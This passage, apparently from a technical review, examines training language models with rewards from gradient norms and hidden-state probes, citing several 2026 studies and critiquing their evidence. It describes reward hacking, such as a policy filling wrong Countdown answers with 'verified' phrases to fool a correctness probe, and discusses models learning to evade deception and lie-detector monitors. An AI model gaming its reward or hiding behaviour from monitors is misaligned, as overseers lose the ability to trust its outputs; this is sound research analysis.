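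If the adapter is on during scoring, the same text can get a different score after every update. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. One matrix produces those vectors, and a later matrix transforms the sum. Doubling the first matrix and halving the second would double the norm of the head's output without changing anything the model writes. An adapter of this size can make only part of such a change, and the update doesn't differentiate through H, so training doesn't directly encourage it. The norms could still drift away from the values the critic was trained on. The paper's regularisation term does little to prevent this, because it compares the policy with the version that wrote the latest answers, not with the starting model. If the adapter is off, the scoring pass works like a frozen reader, and only a change in the text can change H.

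### Rewarding small gradients

*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGOR, a method that uses no reference answers. It computes how strongly training on each answer would change the model and rewards the answers that would change it least.

The quantity it measures is the norm of a gradient, which can be worked out exactly for one token and the output matrix W. The logits are Wh, where h is the hidden state after the final normalisation, and softmax turns them into probabilities p. Let e be a vector with a 1 for the token that the model wrote and 0 elsewhere. The loss is minus the log of that token's probability. Its derivative with respect to the logits is p − e, so the gradient on W is

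(p − e) hᵀ.

Each entry of this matrix is one entry of p − e times one entry of h. Squaring and adding them all gives ‖p − e‖² × ‖h‖², so the norm of the gradient is

‖p − e‖ × ‖h‖.

Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, use the same gradient on W for a different reward. In the toy model from the start, "56" had a probability of 58%, "54" had 32% and "the" had 10%, and h had a norm of 1.73. If the model writes "56", then p − e is (−0.42, 0.32, 0.10), which has norm 0.54, so the gradient has norm 0.54 × 1.73 = 0.93. If it writes "54", which is less likely, the gradient has norm 1.56 and the reward is lower.

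Because of the second factor, a reward for small gradients can favour small hidden states, which is the opposite of choosing answers with a large norm. But the effect on the output matrix is limited, because h has already passed through the final normalisation, so its norm depends only on its direction.

By contrast, the gradient that reaches the layers below the final normalisation is, by the earlier formula for RMSNorm, inversely proportional to the size of the hidden state before that normalisation. A reward for small gradients over all parameters can therefore favour hidden states that are larger before the final normalisation and smaller after it.

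Wen and colleagues use all parameters by default, but also tested the output matrix alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average over three mathematics tests was 69.8% with all parameters and 69.5% with the output matrix. The output matrix alone is therefore the sensible choice, since training took 2 hours 47 minutes with it and 3 hours 35 minutes with all parameters. Training with a verifier took 2 hours 34 minutes.

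### Correcting for length, and what the reward measures

The gradient for a whole answer is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel. Longer answers therefore have smaller gradients: the norm was about 180 for answers of 250 tokens and about 90 for answers of 1,000. If the contributions were independent, the norm would shrink in proportion to 1/√T for an answer of T tokens. Wen and colleagues therefore use the score

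S = −√T × ‖g‖,

where g is the average gradient. The corrected norms are then about 2,850 and 2,840, so length alone no longer earns a reward.

Removing the correction from the 3-billion-parameter model made its answers grow longer and longer. Its accuracy fell to 0.08% on GSM8K and to zero on both programming tests, but stayed at 60.4% on MATH-500. A model that solves most competition problems should still be able to do grade-school arithmetic, so the collapse probably has more to do with the length or format of the answers than with lost ability. Without the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score fell by only 1.5 points.

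The square root also helps explain what the score measures. If the gradients of different tokens are at right angles, then √T × ‖g‖ for the output matrix equals the root mean square of ‖p − e‖ × ‖h‖ over the tokens, which roughly measures how unsure the model was about the tokens it wrote. Wen and colleagues argue that a signal spread over many parameters is harder to exploit than confidence, but for the output matrix the two are closely related.

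The last step replaces the scores of eight answers with their ranks, spaced evenly from −1 to +1. After GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the top answer always has an advantage of 1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, even if all eight are equally good. Ranking prevents extreme scores from dominating, but it also discards the size of the differences between scores.

There is decent evidence that the ranking predicts which answers are right early in training. After ten steps with the 3-billion-parameter model, the answers with the smallest corrected gradient for their question were right 70.5% of the time, and those with the largest were right 52.7% of the time. Choosing the top-ranked answer would beat a random choice by about 7 percentage points. After 20 steps, this advantage fell to 4.5 points. These figures compare answers to the same question, as GRPO does, but they cover only the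 first 20 of 156 steps.

The final results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, look very strong:

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Programming, average | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.1 | 63.0 | 21.7 | 9.7 | 47.2 |
| Verifier | 84.8 | 74.6 | 42.0 | 31.5 | 43.2 |
| Confidence (Intuitor) | 87.2 | 76.2 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 43.0 |
| Small gradients (VIGOR) | 88.7 | 76.2 | 44.4 | 40.4 | 43.1 |

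Intuitor is an earlier method that rewards a model's confidence in its own output. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems. Oddly, a reward with no access to the answers does better than a verifier, and the base model's scores may explain why. Before training, it solved 43.1% of GSM8K, while the smaller 3-billion-parameter model solved 67.9%. The larger model is surely not worse at arithmetic, so much of its 46-point gain may come from learning to finish its answers in a form that the grader accepts. Almost any reward might teach that, including a random one, but Wen and colleagues did not run a control with random rewards.

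Their most useful comparison gives Intuitor the same ranking step as VIGOR. This raises Intuitor's mathematics average from 66.5% to 68.0%, compared with 69.8% for VIGOR, and three quarters of the remaining difference comes from the 83 AMC problems. The gradient may add something beyond confidence, but the evidence is thin. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems, Intuitor scored 25.4% on programming and VIGOR scored 23.6%.

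### Similarity among verified answers

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, keep the verifier and use hidden states only to compare answers that it has already accepted. Their method, Hidden-Align, is an extra term in the training loss and not a reward. The policy writes ten answers to each question. From every correct one, the method takes the last-layer hidden state at the token just before the marker that encloses the final answer. Training then minimises

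DAPO loss + 0.001 × (1 − average cosine similarity between correct answers).

The similarity term is a loss, so its gradient passes through the hidden states and changes them directly, unlike in ordinary policy-gradient training. Cosine similarity ignores the norm, so changing a hidden state's direction can reduce the loss but lengthening it cannot. Correct answers already had a similarity of about 0.84 at this token, so the extra term starts at only about 0.00016. Wang and colleagues think that aligning the states removes what is specific to each line of reasoning and leaves a shared representation of the right decision.

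Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.4% to 41.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.0% to 58.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 60.3% to 65.7% for Qwen3-14B, compared with DAPO alone. The researchers also tried other ways of moving the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, with these averages on four of the benchmarks:

| Extra term | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7 |
| Pull correct answers together | 49.7 |
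| Pull all answers together | 42.6 |
| Push all answers apart | 45.3 |
| Push wrong answers apart from each other | 44.4 |
| Push correct and wrong answers apart | 41.2 |

The experiment had no random control, but pulling all answers together comes close to one because it aligns hidden states regardless of correctness. This gained less than a point, which suggests that the verifier's labels matter. A stricter test would align a random subset of answers the same size as the correct set.

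If the explanation is right, pushing all answers apart should hurt performance, but it gained 3.5 points, so changes of that size may be little more than variation between runs. The 8-point gain depends on a specific setting. Halving the weight of the extra term lowered the average to 43.8%, raising it fivefold gave 40.4%, and applying the term four layers earlier gave 44.2%. The researchers also report the best checkpoint of each run. Repeated runs of the main setting would show how much of its lead is due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it because there were also gains at two other model sizes.

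### Gradients that resemble an expert's

Zheng and colleagues also use a verifier, and reward correct answers further if they resemble an expert's solution. For each token, they take the gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state and multiply it, entry by entry, by that hidden state. They average the results over the answer and scale the average to length 1. They do the same for a worked solution from the training data, and the score b is the cosine between the two vectors. The norm therefore drops out of the score. The reward for a correct answer is

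r = 1 + 0.5 × max(0, b − average b of the correct answers),

and a wrong answer gets zero. Either can also lose points for bad formatting.

Suppose three correct answers have cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are 1.1, 1 and 1. If the group also contains a wrong answer, GRPO's advantages are 0.72, 0.50, 0.50 and −1.72, so they differ mostly by correctness. If the group contains only the three correct answers, the advantages are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Training then discourages two correct answers because they are less similar to the expert's. The paper proves that the bonus never lowers a correct answer's reward, but it can lower that answer's advantage.

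The gains over GRPO are modest in absolute terms. On AIME 2026, single-attempt accuracy rose from 6.8% to 8.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 8.0% to 9.2% for Qwen3-8B. On GPQA-Diamond, a non-mathematics benchmark, it rose from 28.3% to 30.9% for the 4B model and from 32.8% to 34.9% for the 8B model. Each figure is an average over ten separate training runs, far more than the other projects used, so the general pattern of improvement is fairly reliable. But the claim that every gain is statistically significant is doubtful. The smallest gain, obtained with a different training algorithm, is 0.2 points, while single runs typically vary by about one point.

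When the researchers removed the verifier and kept only the similarity score, accuracy fell well below ordinary GRPO. They did not test giving correct answers a random bonus, or comparing them with a worked solution to a different problem. Either test would show whether the similarity itself matters or whether any way of distinguishing between correct answers would work as well. GRPO also does not use the expert solutions, so part of the gain may come from that extra information rather than from the gradients.

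### Movement between layers as the only reward

In *Learning from Within*, a master's thesis from Munich, Hajrullahu (2025) trained models without a verifier, using a score similar to Chain-of-Embedding as the reward. The score averages an answer's hidden states over its tokens to get one vector per layer. It then adds the average length of the steps between neighbouring layers' vectors to the average size of the change from one step to the next, and divides the sum by the distance between the first and last vectors.

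The path used earlier to explain Chain-of-Embedding, from (3, 0) through (3, 4) to (0, 4), has steps of length 4 and 3. The change between the steps is (−3, −4), with length 5, and the direct distance is also 5. The score is 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, while a straight path in two equal steps scores 0.5. The reward is therefore higher for long, bending paths through the layers.

Hajrullahu first measured the score during ordinary training with a verifier, without using it as a reward. The score predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.62 and 0.78 for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These values pool 4,096 answers to 512 questions, so they may partly reflect question difficulty.

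In a second set of runs, the score was the whole reward. Within each group of five answers, the highest score became 1 and the lowest 0. The score rose steadily in all three models, but these were the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Math12k before | Math12k after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 50 | 0 | 58 | 53 |
| 3 billion | 64 | 0 | 61 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73 | 4 | 77 | 76 |

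Hajrullahu stopped the two smaller runs early, after 55 and 115 steps, and let the largest finish all 345. On Math12k, an answer counts only if it appears inside a particular marker, and nothing in the reward encouraged the models to keep using it. The GSM8K grader is more lenient and accepts any matching number. By that measure, the smallest and largest models lost little or no ability, while the 3-billion-parameter model lost a lot. None of the models did better than its verifier-trained version on either test.

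After the models were trained on the score, it no longer separated right from wrong answers in the two smaller models, where the thesis's table gives AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.49. For the largest model, the table gives 0.59 but the text gives 0.81, so the claim that the signal survived there is unreliable.

A random-reward control would have been useful here too, although the result was negative. The verifier-based runs gave 10% of the reward for correct formatting, and the runs on the hidden-state score gave none. If random rewards had also destroyed the format, the missing format reward would explain much of the collapse on Math12k; otherwise, the cause would be the score itself.

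Of the five projects, this one comes closest to rewarding the norm itself, but it divides by the direct distance, so the score does not depend on the overall size of the hidden states. If the reward were a plain norm measured before the final normalisation, a policy scored on its own hidden states could also raise its reward by making them larger, without writing better answers.

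## Training runs rewarded by probes

Two projects from 2026 used a trained probe's output, rather than a norm or another geometric quantity, as the reward for training a language model. Prasad and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its doubtful claims. Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write better answers to science questions. Both groups report large gains. In both projects, the probe ran on a frozen model's hidden states and scored something narrower than the quality of a whole answer.

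### Four probes for finding and correcting false claims

Gemma's long answers to factual questions contain about 64 checkable claims each, and some are invented. Prasad and colleagues built a system that looks for doubtful claims while the model writes. When the system flags a claim, it sends the claim to the model in a separate prompt. The model maintains, corrects or retracts the claim, then writes a short continuation, such as "actually, let me check that" followed by a correction. The system can insert this text into the answer and let the model continue from there.

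The system needs four probes:

| Probe | What it predicts | Layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 |
| Classification | Whether the claim is unsupported | 20 and 30 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixed the error | 20 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdrew the right part of the claim | 20 and 30 |

All four probes are nonlinear. The localization probe is a small transformer with four layers, and the other three are attention probes. An attention probe computes a value for each token from its hidden state, then takes a weighted average of those values, using weights that add up to 1. If three tokens have values of 2, −1 and 0 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 1.2, whereas a plain average would be 0.33. The classification probe does this with 16 sets of weights. It computes 4,096 weighted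 sums of each token's hidden state, while a linear probe computes one.

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model. It extracted about 5 million claims from 76,849 of Gemma's answers and checked each claim twice with web search. The researchers kept a verdict only when both checks agreed, and 23% of the claims were unsupported. Gemma then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the results. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, but 69% of the retractions withdrew the erroneous content. Retracting a claim is much easier than correcting it, so a policy rewarded equally for both would probably learn to retract everything.

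### The reward

Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as a product of legibility, relevance and the probe's score. The frozen original Gemma judges the first two from the text. Because these are yes-or-no judgements, they work as gates:

- An illegible or badly formatted response gets −0.2.
- A vague response gets 0, as does one that mentions the fact-checking set-up or does something other than what it announced.
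- Any other correction gets the correction probe's probability, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. If it is not specific enough, the most it can get is 0.65.
- Any other retraction gets 0.65 times the retraction probe's probability, after subtracting a penalty λ and applying the same limits.

The penalty λ keeps the policy from only retracting. After each round of answers, λ changes by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4), so if 60% of the responses are retractions, it rises by 0.04. Results during training suggest the penalty was necessary. After 60 steps, the policy properly retracted 50% of the false claims the probes had caught and fixed only 3%. By step 96, retractions had fallen to 21% and fixes had risen to 10%.

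During training, all four probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The policy wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. The researchers subtracted the mean reward of those 32 responses from each reward, then divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This avoids the noise that ordinary GRPO magnifies by dividing by each group's own standard deviation.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

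The full system reduced unsupported claims by 58% when it chose among 32 responses to each flagged claim. These are the average counts over three random seeds, calculated from the paper's detailed results:

| Setting | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained policy, nothing inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained policy, corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 |
| The same, minus resolved claims and plus damaged correct ones | 7.4 |

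Of the 58-percentage-point drop, 10 points come from the change in the policy itself. Another 35 come from placing corrections in the text, after which the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The last 13 come from corrections and retractions resolving the claims they address. Retractions count as much as corrections here and were more common (36% of the caught claims, against 22% for corrections).

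Much of this reduction does not require reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues report in their summary that inserting the untrained model's responses gives a 24.9% reduction through their effect on later text. The untrained model in the same system reaches about 31% when the claims those responses resolve are included. The trained policy reaches about 57% when it, like the untrained model, writes only one response per claim, so training on the probe rewards adds roughly 26 percentage points.

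Two comparisons suggest that the probes' scores produced much of that gain. Fine-tuning Gemma on the graded corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning, gave a 39.4% reduction in the one run the researchers evaluated. Using the probes' scores to choose among 256 responses from the untrained model resolved 34% of the caught claims, while using Gemma's own written grades, from 1 to 10, resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on such grades made more false claims than before.

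The trained policy's one clear fault is that it maintained almost none of the correct claims that the classification probe had flagged by mistake, whereas the original model maintained 29% to 43% of them. This follows from the reward, which is zero for maintaining a claim and at least 0.065 for any acceptable correction or retraction. The 58% figure already includes each of these cases as a new error. They are rare, at about one per answer, but a system with a less precise detector would wrongly change or retract many more correct claims.

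Inserted text can also disrupt the rest of an answer. In one example, the policy corrected a detail about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then wrote that it did not know the case at all, and kept retracting whatever it wrote next. About 3% of answers failed in this way.

Other side effects were small. The policy made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer against 63.6), so it did not avoid errors by saying less. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time.

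Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results, so its consistent errors would not show up in the 58%. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error unlikely. But some of the successes are modest. In one randomly chosen example, the policy replaced an invented study with a general remark about numerous studies, and Gemini counted this as a fix.

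### The cost of the reward

To compare costs, Prasad and colleagues assume that Gemini would grade 32,768 responses in each of 300 steps, which would cost $344,064 at $35 per thousand searches. Computing the probe rewards took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which cost $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU per hour. These figures give the roughly ninetyfold saving mentioned at the start.

This estimate leaves out the cost of the labels. Checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten takes about a million searches, and grading the corrections and retractions takes another 660,000. At the same price, the labels cost around $58,000. The saving for a single training run is therefore about sixfold rather than ninetyfold, though it grows with each additional run that reuses the probes.

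### Probe accuracy after training

After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the detection probes on the policy's own hidden states. For answers without inserted text, 88% of the flagged claims were unsupported (the precision), and the probes caught 61% of all unsupported claims (the recall). The paper's counts imply nearly the same figures for the original model, about 90% and 62%. With inserted text, precision was 85%, and recall was 56%, down from about 62% for the original model.

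This is weaker evidence than it seems that a probe stays reliable when used as a reward. The detection probes only determined which claims the policy had to reconsider. The researchers point out that the policy was never rewarded for raising or lowering the probes' scores.

The researchers tested the correction and retraction probes, which did supply the reward, by using them to choose the best of 32 responses from the trained policy. The probes read hidden states from either the policy or the frozen copy, and about 55% of the caught claims were resolved either way. It therefore hardly matters which model's hidden states the probes read, but this does not show that the probes still rank responses well. Choosing among 32 responses instead of taking a single one raised the share of resolved claims from 17% to 31% for the original model, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained policy. Training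 may have made the 32 responses more alike, or it may have taught the policy to write bad responses that the probes rate highly. Measuring the AUROC of the two probes on the trained policy's responses would help to separate these explanations.

### A linear probe that checks one criterion at a time

Xie and colleagues used a much simpler probe. Their science questions come with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The frozen Qwen3-1.7B reads the question, the answer and one criterion, followed by the question of whether the answer meets it. A linear probe on the last token's hidden state gives the probability p that it does. The reward is the weighted average

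R = Σ |w| p / Σ |w|,

where w is a criterion's weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the reward is 0.64.

The researchers first tested several designs on fixed answers with labels from GPT-4o:

| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | Training questions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 50 | 0.767 |
| Linear, last token | 100 | 0.805 |
| Linear, last token | 500 | 0.828 |
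| Linear, last token | 1,000 | 0.834 |
| Small neural network, last token | 1,000 | 0.840 |
| Linear, last token, average of last four layers | 1,000 | 0.839 |
| Linear, average over tokens | 1,000 | 0.761 |

A hundred questions are nearly enough, and a more complex probe adds almost nothing. With only 50 questions, averaging over tokens does worse than using the last token, probably because the criterion comes after the answer in the prompt. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the answer's hidden states are the same for every criterion. They dilute the average without helping to decide whether the answer meets the criterion. This problem does not arise when a probe judges the answer as a whole, as in the work by Du and colleagues.

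Much of the probe's lead over written verdicts comes from its training labels. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B to write GPT-4o's verdicts raised its macro-F1 from 0.443 to 0.708, closing about two thirds of the gap to the probe. The probe, trained on labels from the same source, still scored higher.

For the reward, the researchers fitted a new linear probe on 500 labelled answers, which cost about $2.43. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 800 steps and repeated the run with other judges. GPT-4o graded each final policy on 100 new questions. Where the researchers report it, the table also gives the training judge's average reward on a sample of 32 answers at step 800.

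| Judge used for the reward | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Final score from GPT-4o | 95% interval | Judge's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 | – |
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 | – |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 | 0.911 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 | – |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 | 1.000 |
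| Written verdicts, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 | 0.706 |

The 1.7B probe produced the best policy, but its lead of 0.049 over written verdicts is about the size of the standard error, and each judge had only one training run. The safer conclusion is that the probe did about as well with much less judging time. Total training time fell less sharply, from 11 hours 12 minutes with written verdicts to 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe, because the policy still has to write its answers.

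Using GPT-4o as the final grader also favours the probe, which was trained on GPT-4o's labels, whereas the 8B judge was only prompted. In a blind comparison, a member of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions, and the untrained one on 6. This confirms that training improved the answers, but does not compare the two judges. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe-trained policy's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, so the improvement extended beyond answers graded with rubrics.

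### The most accurate probe trained the worst policy

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed answers, but the policy trained with it scored lowest of all the trained policies. By step 800, the probe gave every sampled answer a reward of almost exactly 1, and the average standard deviation of rewards within a group was 0.0005. One of the resulting answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it a zero.

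Xie and colleagues suggest that such similar rewards leave GRPO too little variation to learn from. This is only partly convincing because, if they used GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, the policy still got strong updates. Those updates followed tiny differences between probabilities near 1, which are probably mostly noise.

The 1.7B probe's scores were also too high, averaging 0.911 against GPT-4o's 0.643. The gap was smaller for written verdicts (0.706 against 0.594). These gaps are approximate because the two averages come from different questions, but they are consistent with over-optimisation, even in the most successful run.

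Training with the 8B probe more than doubled the untrained policy's score, even though the probe saturated. Perhaps the probe gave useful rewards before then. But the starting model had no chat training, and one of its published answers just repeats definitions, so almost any reward might have taught it to answer properly. The researchers again report no run with random or shuffled rewards to test this.

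### What the two successful runs have in common

| | Prasad and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The probe judges | One response to one flagged claim | One criterion for one answer |
| Reader model | Frozen copy of the starting policy | Frozen, separate and smaller model |
| Reward probe | Attention over tokens | Linear, last token |
| Labels for the reward probes | About 630,000 responses | 3,766 criterion verdicts |
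| Other checks in the reward | Legibility, relevance, matching action | None |
| Responses used in training | About 11.8 million | 25,600 |

Both projects froze the reader, used a KL penalty to limit how far the policy could move, and rewarded it with a probe that measured a specific property of a specific piece of text. In an arithmetic experiment, by contrast, a probe for overall correctness was the only reward, and accuracy collapsed. Neither project removed the three conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

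Xie and colleagues show that a linear probe, which takes little compute, can guide a short run without other checks in the reward, though the 8B result shows that this can easily go wrong. Prasad and colleagues trained on over 400 times as many responses, so their result is better evidence about heavy optimisation. But their text-based checks blocked some of the easiest ways to exploit the probes, such as vague or garbled corrections.

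A probe also has to work on text it was not fitted on. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other models to their test set, the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. A probe fitted on science rubrics reached 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe fitted on medicine.

### Does rewarding a probe spoil it as a monitor?

Developers can also use a probe to monitor a deployed model for false claims, deception or other problems. Some safety researchers object to rewarding a model on the same kind of signal. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong forum discussion, gives the general objection that optimisation pressure on a technique for understanding models eventually degrades it. The model may keep the unwanted behaviour and learn to express it in a way that the probe misses. This would be worse than a failed training run, because the falling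 probe score would look like success. In other experiments, models rewarded for escaping a probe have learned to do so.

The discussion responds to *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad, Fel and their colleagues work. Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail, and offers two replies.

The first is to run the reward probe on a frozen copy, so that the policy can raise its reward only by changing its text. Goodfire cites the hallucination project as evidence, since probes could still detect false claims by the trained policy. But this evidence is indirect, because different probes supplied the reward. And if the policy finds false text that the reward probe rates highly, the same probe will also miss that text when used as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this in their run, but say it could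 happen with more optimisation.

More direct support comes from Fel and colleagues, who trained models against probes for several kinds of unwanted behaviour. The original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient flowed through its score. When they let gradients through in the experiment on cheating, the cheating stopped but the probe became much less accurate, though a newly fitted linear probe worked again. In another experiment, which trained a model to give less harmful answers, a fixed direction on a frozen copy of the model reduced harmfulness more than continuously updated probes did at the same level of usefulness, and left the trained policy easier to monitor. This fits a common worry that refitting the reward probe during training puts pressure on every direction from which a linear probe could read the behaviour, instead of only the one direction a fixed probe uses.

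The second reply is to train with one set of tools and test with another. Goodfire suggests fast tools for training, where they have to run constantly, and slower, more thorough ones for a final check before release. How much this helps depends on whether the two tools make the same mistakes. Suppose the reward probe and a held-out probe each miss 10% of false claims, and training leads the policy to make only false claims that the reward probe misses. The held-out probe still catches 90% of these claims if the two probes' mistakes are independent, but none if both probes miss exactly the same claims. Two linear probes fitted to the same labels would probably be closer to the second case. Goodfire concedes that shared assumptions limit how different such tools can be, and calls all solutions to this problem hypothetical for now.

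The replies on LessWrong are divided. One argues that using a model's internal signals to select what it learns works only if developers can interpret all those signals, because training pressure otherwise shifts to the parts they don't understand. Another points to human compassion, which can be triggered just by believing that a friend is suffering, but doesn't fade with age. The analogy suggests that a reward tied to internal states can be stable, but it is weak evidence about whether a reward from a probe on a language model would be.

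The objection is weakest against the project by Xie and colleagues. Their probe scores text using the hidden states of a separate small model, which is similar to how a standard reward model works. Nobody would rely on that probe to monitor the policy's own hidden states. The risk is greatest when the reward comes from a probe for a behaviour that a model could hide, such as deception, and developers have no other way to detect that behaviour.

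A held-out probe can also fail when training does not optimize against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites evidence that, after reinforcement learning with a verifier, deception probes fitted on other kinds of data got worse, while probes fitted on the same kind stayed effective. A held-out probe therefore needs testing with fresh labels after training, even though it was not used in the reward.

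Reading hidden states from a frozen model also does not fix a probe that was poor to begin with. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the lie detector read the original model's hidden states, and a check with a probe refitted to the policy's own hidden states showed that this choice had not inflated the results. The detector's AUROC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one, but those figures combine lies the models were instructed to tell with lies they told unprompted. At the threshold used in training, the detector caught only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's.

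## How training breaks the score, and how to detect it

Probes that score a single claim or criterion have guided training with some success, but a probe for the correctness of whole answers failed in that role. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy tested such a probe on a task where an exact verifier could measure accuracy. Using the probe to choose among finished answers raised accuracy by 12 points, but using it as the only reward in training reduced the policy's accuracy by more than half.

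### A probe that chose well

A Countdown problem gives three or four small numbers and a target, and the answer must be an equation that uses each number once. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. The verifier gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no equation.

Yeung and Ramaswamy took a Qwen2.5-0.5B model already fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained it for 100 steps on the verifier's reward. They used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. The model's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. They then fitted a linear probe to the layer-16 hidden state at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, just before the final answer. On 406 new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 with all problems pooled. Within a problem the AUROC averaged 0.927, so the probe did much more than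 identify easy problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, the pooled AUROC was 0.974.

| Use of the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 54.9% |
| Take the highest-scoring of 16 answers | 67.0% |
| Sample until an answer scores 0.95, up to 16 times | 67.5%, with 6.3 answers on average |
| Answer only if the score is at least 0.86 (about half of cases) | 98.0% |

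The table in the project report gives 67.7% for the probe combined with a majority vote but has no result for the vote alone, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain required a probe.

In these tests the small model often wrote several answers in one response. A second probe, fitted to the hidden state where each answer begins, picked a correct answer 66.1% of the time. Always taking the last answer was correct 57.4% of the time, and a perfect choice would have reached 67.1%. In 490 responses the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the second probe's average score fell from 0.856 at the right answer to 0.154 at the wrong one. The hidden states at the wrong answer showed no sign of still encoding that the first answer was right.

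### The same probe as the only reward

In two further runs of 100 steps, the reward was the first probe's probability that the answer was correct. Run A started from the verifier-trained policy, whose answers the probe had been trained on. Run B started from the earlier fine-tuned model. The verifier graded the rollouts but did not affect training.

| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run A: KL | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier | Run B: KL |
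|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0 | 0.471 | 0.298 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.08 | 0.863 | 0.190 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.10 | 0.925 | 0.207 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.23 | 0.957 | 0.215 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.26 | 0.990 | 0.203 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.37 | 0.990 | 0.166 | 0.54 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy call the verifier columns accuracy, but the columns appear to show average rewards, which include the 0.1 given for readable wrong answers. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in run A and from 29.0% to 7.3% in run B. If every wrong answer was readable, 7.3% accuracy gives an average reward of 0.073 + 0.1 × 0.927 = 0.166, which matches the table.

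Quality never rose by more than 0.01 here, whereas over-optimisation is usually described as a rise in quality followed by a fall. In run A, the probe's average rose by 0.10 and the verifier's fell by 0.05 over the roughly 30 steps in which the project report describes them as moving together. In run B, the verifier's average had dropped by a third after 20 steps. A poor fit to the starting policy can't explain this, because probes fitted on one of the two starting models kept an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the other.

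The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy. Its coefficient was 0.001. If that coefficient multiplied the logged KL, the penalty at the end of run B was about 0.0005, compared with a reward of 0.99.

### What the policy learned to write

To find out how the policy raised its score, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase in the reasoning, such as "let me", "step by step", "therefore" and claims to have verified the result.

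| | Verifier-trained policy | Run B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of phrase per response | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Responses with three or more | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong responses with three or more | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between phrases and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

For the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the run B policy answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. The equation uses every number once and looks like a solution. In the probe's training data, solution-like phrases appeared with correct equations, and few wrong answers contained many of them, so the data gave little basis for distinguishing such phrases from correctness. The probe also reads the hidden state before the final equation, so the reward did not depend on the equation itself.

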